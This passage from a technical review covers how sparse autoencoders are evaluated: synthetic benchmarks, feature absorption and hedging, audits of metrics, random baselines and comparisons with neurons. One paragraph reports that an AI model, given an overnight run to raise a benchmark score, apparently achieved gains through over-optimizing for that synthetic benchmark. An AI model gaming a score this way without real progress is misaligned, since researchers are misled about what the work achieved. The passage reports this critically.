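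The low recovery rates may therefore not hold for real networks. The results still show that explained variance can't measure recovery, because SAEs with the same explained variance recovered between 7% and 43% of the features.

### A larger benchmark

SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average crowding of 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in Gemma-2-2B. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a specific feature such as "dog" can be active only if its parent, "animal", is active too. The program generates each sample in four steps:

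1. It draws which features are active, using shared random factors that make some features tend to occur together.
2. It switches off every child whose parent is inactive. If several children of one parent remain, it keeps one at random, since an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
3. It gives each active feature a strength, usually between 4 and 5, and scales a child's strength with its parent's.
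4. It adds up the features' directions, multiplied by their strengths, plus a small constant offset.

On average, 34 features are active at once. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than the models have features.

The benchmark scores recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature so that total similarity is highest, then averages the absolute cosines between the paired directions. A dictionary of random directions would score about 0.15 on MCC. F₁ combines precision and recall, as in the board-game studies, to measure whether a latent fires at the right times. Shi and colleagues also separate direction from firing, because an SAE can do well on one and badly on the other. In SynthSAEBench, the best directions and the most accurate firing occur at different numbers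 of active latents.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F₁ scores, with F₁ peaking at about 0.88, despite poor explained variance. Probes trained on the true feature labels reached an average F₁ of 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect these features along single directions, but the SAEs did not fully use it.

Matching-pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. They pick the latent that best fits the input, subtract its contribution, and repeat this on the remainder a fixed number of times, with no separate encoder.

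Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the number of dimensions from 768 to values between 256 and 1,536 to find out what matching pursuit was fitting. With fewer dimensions the features overlap more, and the other designs explained less variance. Matching pursuit explained more, even though its MCC and F₁ fell, because a wrong latent is more useful for reconstruction when there are fewer dimensions. Among 4,096 random directions, the one closest to a given vector accounts for about 5% of the vector's squared length in 256 dimensions but only 1% in 1,536. Matching pursuit looks for a good fit to each new remainder, so it can exploit these accidental overlaps 25 times per input.

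The ranking of the other designs is less certain. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAEs on SynthSAEBench with 20 active latents, TopK had the highest average similarity to the true features (0.64) and Matryoshka the lowest (0.31). They used a slightly different score and the training settings from their earlier experiment. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, and they added a training term that revives inactive latents in Matryoshka SAEs, so differences in training may explain much of the conflict between the two rankings. Later users have also changed the data. The full-width experiment in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) has as many latents as features and doesn't scale child features with their parents, so its scores won't be comparable with the standard ones.

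The benchmark is also easy to optimize for. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how a researcher asked Anthropic's model Claude to improve the F₁ score and left it to work overnight. By morning the score had risen from 0.88 to 0.95, and within another day it matched the probes at 0.97, which shows that an SAE with 4,096 latents can reach that level. But in the discussion of the post, the researcher suspected that many of the gains came from over-optimizing for this one synthetic model, and planned to test the new SAE on a set of models with different properties.

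### Splitting, absorption and hedging

**Feature splitting** happens when several latents divide up the inputs that contain one feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that breaks into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. It resembles the split cells in calcium imaging, except that the latents divide up the feature's activity c and share its direction a:

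ac = ac′ + ac″

When a feature is split across latents, the reconstruction and the sparsity penalty are again unchanged, because only one of the latents fires on each input. The latents are never active together, unlike the pieces of a split cell, so a researcher has to find them by comparing their directions. Latents with similar directions are also harder to interpret than matching pieces of a cell. Two halves of a cell are clearly one object, but a network might represent commas separately from other punctuation, in which case the split would be correct.

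**Feature absorption** happens when a general latent stops firing on inputs where a more specific one can take over. Suppose "animal" has direction (1, 0), "dog" has direction (0, 1), and every dog is also an animal. The SAE has two latents, and both solutions below reconstruct the activations exactly.

| | Animal, not a dog | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Correct latents, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
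| Absorbed latents, with directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 |

For a dog, the sparsity penalty is 2λ with the correct latents but only 1.41λ with the absorbed ones, so training favors the wrong solution. An ordinary encoder can easily produce this solution by computing x₁ − x₂ for the first latent and 1.41x₂ for the second, then setting negative values to zero. When training instead sets a fixed limit on active latents, absorption leaves room for another latent to be active.

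The "animal" latent has exactly the right direction, so its cosine-based score is perfect. But it doesn't fire on dogs, so if 20% of animals are dogs, it misses 20% of animals and its F₁ is 0.89. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found this pattern in a synthetic experiment and proved that absorption lowers the training loss when features form such a hierarchy. Matryoshka SAEs may resist absorption because the first group of latents has to reconstruct dogs without the more specific latents outside the group. SynthSAEBench contains many feature hierarchies, so SAEs that resist absorption score higher on it.

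In microscopy, absorption would correspond to a component that covers two cells and is assigned the first cell's light whenever both fire. The first cell's trace would then lack a real transient rather than contain a false one. Gauthier and colleagues' check examines only the transients that the program reported, so it can't find missing ones. The self-consistency test proposed earlier for latents can't detect absorption either, because the "animal" latent is correct every time it fires.

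Detecting absorption in a language model requires an independent way to find the inputs a latent misses. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a method that trains a probe to recognize words with a given first letter, for example S, and identifies the main latents for that letter. It then finds words that the probe gets right but these latents miss. If another active latent points in a similar direction to the probe and contributes strongly to the probe's output, the method counts the case as absorption.

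**Feature hedging** happens when an SAE has too few latents and mixes correlated features in one of them. *Feature Hedging* (2025) gives an example with a single latent and two features. The first feature is active on 25% of inputs, and the second is active on 5%, always together with the first. If the features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions, a latent that points exactly along the first leaves an average squared error of 0.05. Ignoring offsets, the best direction is tilted 13° toward the second feature, which reduces the error to 0.038. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the second feature occurs only with the first, so including it doesn't make the latent fire more often. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent includes a negative amount of the second.

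Hedging is the closest of the three to the false transients in calcium imaging, where light from an unlisted cell is attributed to a listed one. But the false signal in calcium imaging can appear even when the listed cell's footprint is correct, while hedging changes the latent's direction. Adding a second latent doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The features in the example form a hierarchy, so an SAE with two latents would show absorption instead of hedging.

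### Testing the metrics

Researchers usually rank SAEs for language models with indirect metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these metrics from SAEBench, the standard collection.

Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept using only a few latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier for one attribute, such as profession, that relies on another, such as gender. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession and checks whether classifiers for other professions still work.

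Chanin tested whether a metric gives the same SAE the same score when rerun with a different random seed, and whether it ranks SAEs correctly on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Chanin also tested whether the metric's score improves as an SAE trains, and whether it distinguishes one SAE from another. The SynthSAEBench test used 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven sparsity levels. The training test tracked four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The table shows selected results. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the metric put the SAEs in the same order as MCC.

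| Metric | Variation between reruns | Rank correlation with MCC | Trend during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 1.2% | 0.48 to 0.70 | Up |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.2% | – | Up |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 4.4% | 0.65 | Down for two of four SAEs |
| SCR, 500 removed | 6.2% | −0.64 | Down |
| TPP, 10 removed | 39% | −0.03 | Up |
| TPP, 500 removed | 2.8% | 0.60 | Down |

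SCR's most striking failure was ranking a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs when 10 latents were removed, the usual setting. Chanin built this dictionary from the true directions and activations of the 4,096 most frequent features. One likely reason for the low ranking is that a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted attribute, so removing eight or nine more can only destroy useful information. An SAE that spreads the attribute over ten latents would have an advantage. This would also explain why SCR ranked better SAEs lower when 500 latents were removed.

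Chanin also found that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variants of the synthetic data. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, too few to measure a rank correlation precisely, so this result is much weaker evidence than the perfect dictionary's low ranking.

The most reliable metric was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the classifier's settings by cross-validation. But it uses only the latents' activations, so when Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions among its latents, the score stayed at 0.881, although the latents now added the wrong directions to the reconstruction. An SAE with random weights and the same number of active latents scored 0.745. The scores of SCR and TPP, which are less reliable, fell to nearly zero after the shuffling. RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents changes one fact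 without changing others, also detected it.

Chanin also compared four versions of the Matryoshka design, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 measurements could clearly distinguish differences between the versions from random variation. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, so the most precise measurements available are of a property that matching pursuit can improve without recovering features. Researchers who compare similar SAEs using a single run of the other metrics may often be choosing between them by chance.

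### Latents with the right direction that never fire

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested whether latents that match a feature's direction also play the right causal role. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions and reconstruct them, instead of choosing the directions at random. Some features mattered more to the training objective than others, and the network dropped the 10 least important. It represented the other 22, so Bal could measure the directions of those features from the network's weights.

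Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the eight-dimensional activations and matched each feature to the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity. For each match, Bal presented the feature alone, checked whether the latent fired, and measured how removing the latent changed the network's output. In a second test, Bal forced the latent to be active when the feature was absent.

In a good SAE with four active latents, all 22 features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.90. Two of the matched latents never fired in 500 samples containing their feature, even though their cosines were above 0.999. Removing them had no effect.

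The cause was a pair of features that the network had stored in opposite directions, as in the smallest example of superposition. The SAE used one latent for both. Its absolute cosine with each feature was nearly 1, but because the encoder sets negative values to zero, the latent fired for the first feature and not for the second, which made it useless for detecting the second. It still worked well for steering the second feature: forcing the latent to a negative value produced that feature, changing its output 310 times as much as the others on average.

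This failure comes partly from how the score is computed. Keeping the sign of the cosine would have exposed these two matches, and MCC's one-to-one pairing would have prevented the same latent from counting twice. Absorption is harder to catch because the latent points in the right direction, with the right sign, but doesn't activate on some inputs that contain the feature.

The audit's abstract reports that up to 77% of features above the 0.90 threshold had latents that never fired. That figure comes from a poor SAE with 13 active latents, where 17 of all 22 matched latents never fired, but only one of those 17 had a cosine above 0.90. When Bal retrained this SAE with a fully repeatable procedure, 3 of the 18 features above the threshold had latents that never fired. Retraining also raised recovery from about 11% of features in the original runs to 18 of 22, so this SAE is too unstable to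 provide a typical failure rate.

Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for the language model GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.50. Seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never fired. With so few cases, the true share of matched latents that never fire could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. The evidence still supports checking that a latent fires before using it to monitor a model.

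### What a more realistic simulator would need

Like the simplest calcium-imaging simulations, Korznikov and colleagues' data and SynthSAEBench follow the same model that the method under test assumes. Success on such data shows that an SAE can solve the assumed problem, but not that a language model's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions.

Failures on synthetic data are more informative, but they don't prove that a design will fail on real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test, arguing that a design that fails when its assumptions hold has little hope on real models. This would follow if the synthetic data were easier than real activations in every respect. But the data could be more crowded than a real layer or contain stronger hierarchies, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how to set these properties.

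The designers' best evidence that the benchmark is realistic is that it reproduces several patterns seen with language models, such as Matryoshka's good probing scores and poor reconstruction. This evidence is weaker because they included hierarchy and correlation after earlier work had linked them to SAE failures. They also matched the average length of the activation vectors to a layer of the small language model Pythia-160m. The developers of NAOMi, the detailed simulator of brain tissue, compared its output with real recordings more thoroughly. Researchers could easily compare synthetic and real activations in the same way, for example by measuring the share of variance in each principal component. They could also train SAEs of several sizes on both kinds of data and check whether latents reappear across sizes at similar rates. Peng and colleagues have measured these rates for real models.

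Other simulations already include some of the missing properties. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) builds activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, instead of single directions. SAEs captured the spaces containing these shapes best at an intermediate sparsity. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a constant offset to one of 50 dimensions and varies its size up to about 50 times the spread of the data. SynthSAEBench's offset has a length of 0.5, compared with 28 for a typical activation vector. A realistic simulator would also need to give related features similar directions and make features persist through a passage of text instead of redrawing them for every sample.

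Adding such properties one at a time covers only the problems researchers already know about. NAOMi partly avoids this limitation by simulating the tissue and the microscope, which then produce the mixing. For SAEs, researchers could generate data from known variables and train a network on a task that requires them, so that training determines how the variables are represented. Bal's experiment does this on a tiny scale. Its network discarded 10 features and stored others as opposites, which data made from random directions would not have included. A larger version could use text from an artificial language with a known grammar and known topics. Before scoring an SAE, researchers would have to change one variable at a time and record how the activations responded, to find out which variables the network had kept and whether each had a fixed direction.

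## Sparse autoencoders on language models: random baselines and repeated training

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model trained on ordinary text, so researchers can't score an SAE on how many it recovers. Instead, they can randomize part of the experiment and see how much of a good score remains.

### Freezing half of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE itself. Alongside ordinary SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, they trained three handicapped versions:

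- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps its random starting direction, and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine with its starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent reads the activations along a random direction. Training can adjust only its firing threshold and its decoder direction.

The researchers compared the versions on explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For interpretability, a language model read the passages that activated a latent most strongly and described what they had in common. A second copy of the model used this description to tell 50 passages that activated the latent from 50 that didn't, and its accuracy was the interpretability score. Sparse probing used only the most relevant latent for each concept. For causal editing, the researchers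 copied latent activations from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The causal editing score averages the success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others.

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs), sparse probing (0.69 and 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 and 0.72). The baseline scores come from more than one baseline, as the results for one layer of Gemma show.

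| | Explained variance | Interpretability | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The baseline figures for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at probing. The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE at probing but does badly at editing. When the probe could use five latents instead of one, the trained SAE's lead over the best baseline grew from 0.03 to 0.05.

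A probing score of 0.5 is also no better than guessing. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5 on the editing test, because it fails the first half completely and passes the second half completely. One frozen SAE for Llama explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAEs for that layer scored only about 0.53 on editing, and the soft-frozen versions scored 0.52. This near tie mostly shows that none of these dictionaries was good at editing facts.

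Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The other 19 comparisons don't show equal performance, because each score averages only three training runs. In the table, the probing gap of 0.03 is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin considers necessary to tell two single runs apart.

A more basic problem is that interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent fires. The encoder can still learn this with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, so good scores with those decoders don't show that random latents can pass. The frozen encoder is the right baseline, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will follow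 any given concept by luck. Anyone who reports a probing score should therefore also report the score of a frozen encoder of the same size.

### How much a nearly frozen direction can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. If r is a latent's starting direction, the rule allows it to become

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. The length of the learned part is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature.

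The sum of several latents can match u more closely than a single latent does. If ten of them learn the same u from different starting points, their sum has a learned part of length 6 and a random part of length about 0.8√10 = 2.5, because the random parts mostly point in different directions. The learned part then makes up 85% of the sum's squared length.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying within the permitted distance of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out near-exact matches, but not a cosine of 0.6. They also tightened the limit, which provides a better test of the objection. The bottom row shows a fully frozen decoder with uniformly random directions. (The frozen decoder in the earlier table used random directions with the same covariance as the activations.)

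| Minimum cosine with the start | Longest learned part | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Learning matters a great deal for editing, but a learned part of only 0.31 closes three quarters of the gap between the frozen and trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues are still right that the score can't be used to certify a direction, because it barely distinguishes a trained direction from one whose squared length is 90% random.

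### SAEs on untrained transformers

Another baseline randomizes the language model and trains the SAE normally. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that the latents often received interpretability scores similar to those of latents from trained transformers. Korznikov and colleagues list this result among the known limitations of SAEs, as an example of SAEs finding features in networks with no learned structure.

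One reply is that random weights preserve information from the input, as they do in Othello networks. An untrained transformer assigns each token (a fragment of text) its own random vector, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The activations for "Paris" therefore contain a direction for "Paris", along with traces of earlier tokens. An SAE latent for this direction represents something that is really in the network, and the description "fires on the word Paris" will predict its firing almost perfectly. On this view, the mistake is to infer from a high score that the network learned the feature.

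The untrained network serves the same purpose as the surrogate recordings for ICA. It keeps the regularities of text but lacks whatever training added, so it can reveal when a score depends only on those regularities. Automatic interpretability is such a score, since a latent that detects a single word receives the maximum. A harder test would check whether latents distinguish Paris the city from Paris the Trojan prince. In a later version of their paper, Heap and colleagues recommend routine use of random baselines, along with measures of how abstract a latent is.

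A more demanding score can distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. In chess experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, SAEs could reconstruct the board from a trained network but not from an untrained one. The latest move often doesn't show which piece is on a given square, so a latent that only detects tokens can't score well. Language has no equally complete answer key, but researchers could build a partial one from facts that depend on context, such as who "she" refers to in a story.

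### Retraining with a new seed

An SAE also starts from random weights, so researchers can train it again on the same activations and compare the dictionaries, much as ICASSO compares repeated runs of ICA. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose did this in 2025 for one layer of Llama 3 8B. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents each, differing only in their random seed, shared about 30% of their latents. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty.

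The same year, Xiangchen Song and colleagues (not the group behind the NAOMi simulator) argued that researchers should prioritize consistency. They proposed measuring it with MCC, the average cosine similarity of matched directions, by comparing an SAE with a second SAE instead of with the true features. TopK SAEs on language models scored about 0.80.

An overlap of 30% and an average cosine similarity of 0.80 could describe the same pair of dictionaries. If 30% of the feature pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.74, the average would be 0.80, but a researcher who required a cosine above 0.8 would count only 30% as shared. Papers that report overlap should therefore state the similarity they required for a match.

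*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* changes the TopK design in three ways to make repeated runs agree:

1. Latents can be negative. The SAE keeps the 40 latents with the largest absolute values, so one direction can represent both a feature and its opposite.
2. A penalty discourages overlap between latents that compete for the same input. It takes the 80 strongest latents, adds up each one's squared cosines with the other 79, and averages the sums. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the result would be 79/768, or 0.10.
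3. The encoder takes five steps instead of one. At each step, the latents that are already active can raise or lower the readings of the others, which helps correct for overlap.

The team trained each version with several seeds, both on synthetic data made from 4,096 random directions and on activations from one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. In the table, "directions" is the average cosine similarity of matched pairs. "Active latents" is the number of latents active in both runs for the same input, divided by the number active in at least one.

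| | Synthetic: directions | Synthetic: active latents | Pythia: directions | Pythia: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative latents | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Negative latents and penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| All three changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the synthetic data, the complete design gave almost the same result on every run. On Pythia, allowing negative latents was the only change that improved both measures. Two runs of that version shared about 31 of their 40 active latents, compared with 23 for TopK and 22 for the complete design.

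The synthetic test also favors negative latents by construction. About half of the planted strengths are negative, so an ordinary TopK SAE would need two latents per direction but has only one.

The penalty reduced overlap on Pythia from 0.18 to 0.11, close to the value for random directions. It raised agreement on active latents from 0.40 to 0.47 when the team replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower search for the best latents, but it didn't improve agreement with the ordinary encoder.

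The complete design had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia, so the team concludes that its encoder is capable enough and that the remaining obstacle is optimization. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations are not sparse sums of 4,096 fixed directions. The supporting theorem guarantees close agreement only as the reconstruction error approaches zero, and the error was 0.001 on the synthetic data but 0.148 on Pythia. At that higher error, different solutions could fit about equally well, and a more flexible encoder can reach more of them. SynthSAEBench could help decide between these explanations because it has four times as many features as its standard SAE has latents. If the complete design became unstable there too, having more features than latents could be enough to explain the Pythia result.

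### Artifacts or samples from a longer list

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* argues that if two SAEs find different candidate mechanisms, they can't both be correct. That follows if each dictionary is supposed to be complete. Otherwise, each SAE may have found real mechanisms that the other missed.

Ecologists use the overlap between species lists to estimate how many species there are. Suppose each run draws its 131,072 latents at random from a larger set of real features. If 30% of one run's latents also appear in another, the full set contains about 131,072/0.3, or 437,000 features. At the other extreme, 30% of the latents could be real and appear in every run, while the rest are artifacts that never recur. Both cases give the same overlap between two runs, but further runs would distinguish them.

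| | Each run samples real features | Unshared latents are artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1's latents that recur in run 2 | 30% | 30% |
| Run 1's latents that recur in both runs 2 and 3 | 9% | 30% |
| Run 1's latents that recur in neither | 49% | 70% |
| Distinct latents after ten runs | about 425,000 | about 957,000 |

Common features are easier to find than rare ones, so they would recur in every run while rare ones appeared in only some. Even if all of them were real, this would look much like a mixture of real features and artifacts. Researchers would therefore have to compare latents that fire about equally often.

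A more direct test would be to move latents between dictionaries, as Leask and colleagues did with SAEs of different sizes. A researcher could add a latent that only run A found to run B's dictionary, then measure the reconstruction error on new text with the same number of active latents. If the error falls by more than it does after adding a latent that both runs found, run B had missed something. Otherwise, the latent is probably another way of dividing up activity that run B already covers.

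A latent might also fail to recur because the feature spans more than one direction. If the days of the week lie on a circle, one run may place its latents at Monday and Thursday, and another at Tuesday and Saturday. No individual latent would match well, but the latents from both runs would span the same plane. Comparing the planes that groups of latents span would reveal this.

The existing evidence doesn't settle which reading is closer to the truth. Peng and colleagues found that most latents from small SAEs reappear in larger ones, which suggests a small dictionary is partly a sample from a longer list. But in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiments, most latents matched no true feature. Until someone runs these tests, an unshared latent is unconfirmed rather than false. Recurrence doesn't prove a latent is correct, either. Absorption lowers the training loss, so an "animal"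 latent that doesn't fire on dogs could easily reappear with every seed.

### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

A researcher who has labeled text may want to know which latents are related to the labels. With thousands of latents to choose from, many will appear to be related by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with knockoffs, which are artificial variables that imitate the latents but add no information about the labels. The test used movie reviews labeled positive or negative and an SAE for the small language model Pythia-70M:

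1. Record the latents for 4,096 sentences, and keep the 512 of 32,768 latents with the highest average activation.
2. Create a knockoff of each latent without looking at the labels. The knockoffs have the same variances and covariances as the originals, and each has the same covariances with the other latents as its original does.
3. Train a sparse classifier to predict the label from all 1,024 variables, so that each latent competes with its knockoff.
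4. Compute Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|, where βⱼ is the classifier's weight on latent j and β̃ⱼ is its weight on the knockoff.
5. Find the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of latents with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

and select the latents with Wⱼ ≥ t.

If a latent adds nothing, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates the number of useless latents with W above t. This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless latents among those selected, at or below 10%. The rate is an average over repetitions of the procedure, so more than 10% of the latents in any one selection may be useless.

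Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. By the formula, at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower. This imbalance is the evidence that many of the 129 carry information about sentiment. Any cutoff creates a gap between selected and rejected latents. Enkhbayar reports an effect size of 1.79 for this gap, and splitting pure bell-curve noise at the same point gives about 2.7.

What the test establishes depends on its null hypothesis. Enkhbayar describes this loosely as having no true association with the label. The exact version, which Emmanuel Candès and colleagues gave when they introduced this form of the method in 2018, is

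Y ⊥ Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ

This means the label Y is independent of latent j, given the other 511 latents in the test. Someone who already knew the activations of those 511 would learn nothing more about the sentiment from the activation of latent j.

Rejecting the hypothesis shows that a latent is related to the label in a way that the other 511 don't account for. It doesn't show that the network contains or uses a corresponding feature. A latent that reads the activations along a random direction could also pass, since such a direction often picks up some information about sentiment. Running the same test on an SAE with a frozen encoder would show how often this happens.

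Failing to reject the hypothesis is even less informative. A good latent for French text should fail a test for sentiment, and two identical latents for praise would also fail because each makes the other redundant. Enkhbayar nevertheless concludes that the remaining 75% of the latents represent noise or spurious correlations. Useless latents also produce negative values of W half the time by design, but Enkhbayar interprets the most negative values as a sign of misleading latents.

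The 10% guarantee requires knockoffs whose joint behavior is indistinguishable from that of the original latents. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution with the latents' estimated covariances. One of the top latents was active on only 5% of inputs and exactly zero on the rest, whereas a Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero. To measure how much this mismatch matters, a researcher could generate artificial labels from a few chosen latents and count how many of the others the method selects.

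### Neurons as the baseline to beat

The network's own neurons are a more natural baseline than random versions of an SAE. They require no extra training, and they are known to exist, so researchers only have to work out what they mean. There is little reason to train an SAE unless its features describe the network better than the neurons do.

These neurons are in the feedforward part of each transformer layer. Each neuron computes an activation, multiplies a fixed output vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. Arora and colleagues found that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAEs when they used the neurons' activations. The feedforward part's output would be a weaker baseline, because each of its coordinates mixes contributions from many neurons.

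Cammarata recalls two studies from 2023 that found few interpretable neurons. In one, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and the other, an automated study, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata's new estimate is based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B and counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

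Part of the change comes from better tools and newer models, and part from a broader idea of what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to related inputs as it develops. Observing this during training is good evidence that a particular neuron has one job. But a rater who can connect inputs through a chain of associations could explain almost any collection of them, so raters should also judge random directions, blind to which are random. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing.

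Tigges and colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict their behavior. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and a judge model using them was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages where a neuron fired from random text. Replacing a neuron with activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing it. The team also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. This last result is the most persuasive because it tests the descriptions on inputs outside the data used to produce them.

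The 95% accuracy isn't comparable with the 90% that Korznikov and colleagues report for SAE latents, because the models, describers and test passages all differ. A fair comparison would use the same describer for neurons, SAE latents and random directions from the same layer.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons by the concepts their output vectors add. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about password-cracking software and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. An automatic description of the neuron's inputs didn't mention John.

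The finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts applies only to concepts that a neuron adds at the same time. A neuron could still add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. Facts are also not stored in single neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of these represented related concepts.

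The strongest objection so far comes from inneratom-ai, who found that larger models need more neurons for each token. The share of neurons needed did fall with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one part of their model untouched when they removed neurons.

testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders can't tell whether the findings hold for companies' models with unpublished architectures, though some of the work probably transfers. According to the same essay, researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate unexpected behavior. A description that works on ordinary text may miss the rare firings that matter most for this purpose.

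Neurons and SAEs may also suit different parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition probably occurs in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, SAEs could still be necessary for the residual stream, where Korznikov et al. and Enkhbayar applied them.

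Even there, a researcher could use neurons as a baseline by building a frozen decoder from the output vectors of all the neurons in earlier layers and training only the encoder. If an ordinary SAE beat random directions but not these vectors, its dictionary would offer little beyond what the network's weights already contain.

### Usefulness is a separate question

A latent can be real without being the best tool for a task. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which other methods outperformed SAEs, including a 2025 benchmark on which even simple baselines were better at steering. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports more mixed results for neurons, which usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples but steered models about as well as trained methods. A classifier has an advantage when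 someone has already labeled the concept, so doing worse than one is weak evidence that a latent or neuron is meaningless. Neurons and latents are more valuable when nobody knows what to label, and Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviors in retrained models. Success at a task doesn't establish that a direction is real either, because the soft-frozen SAE edited facts as well as the trained one, even though at least 64% of each direction's squared length came from its random start.
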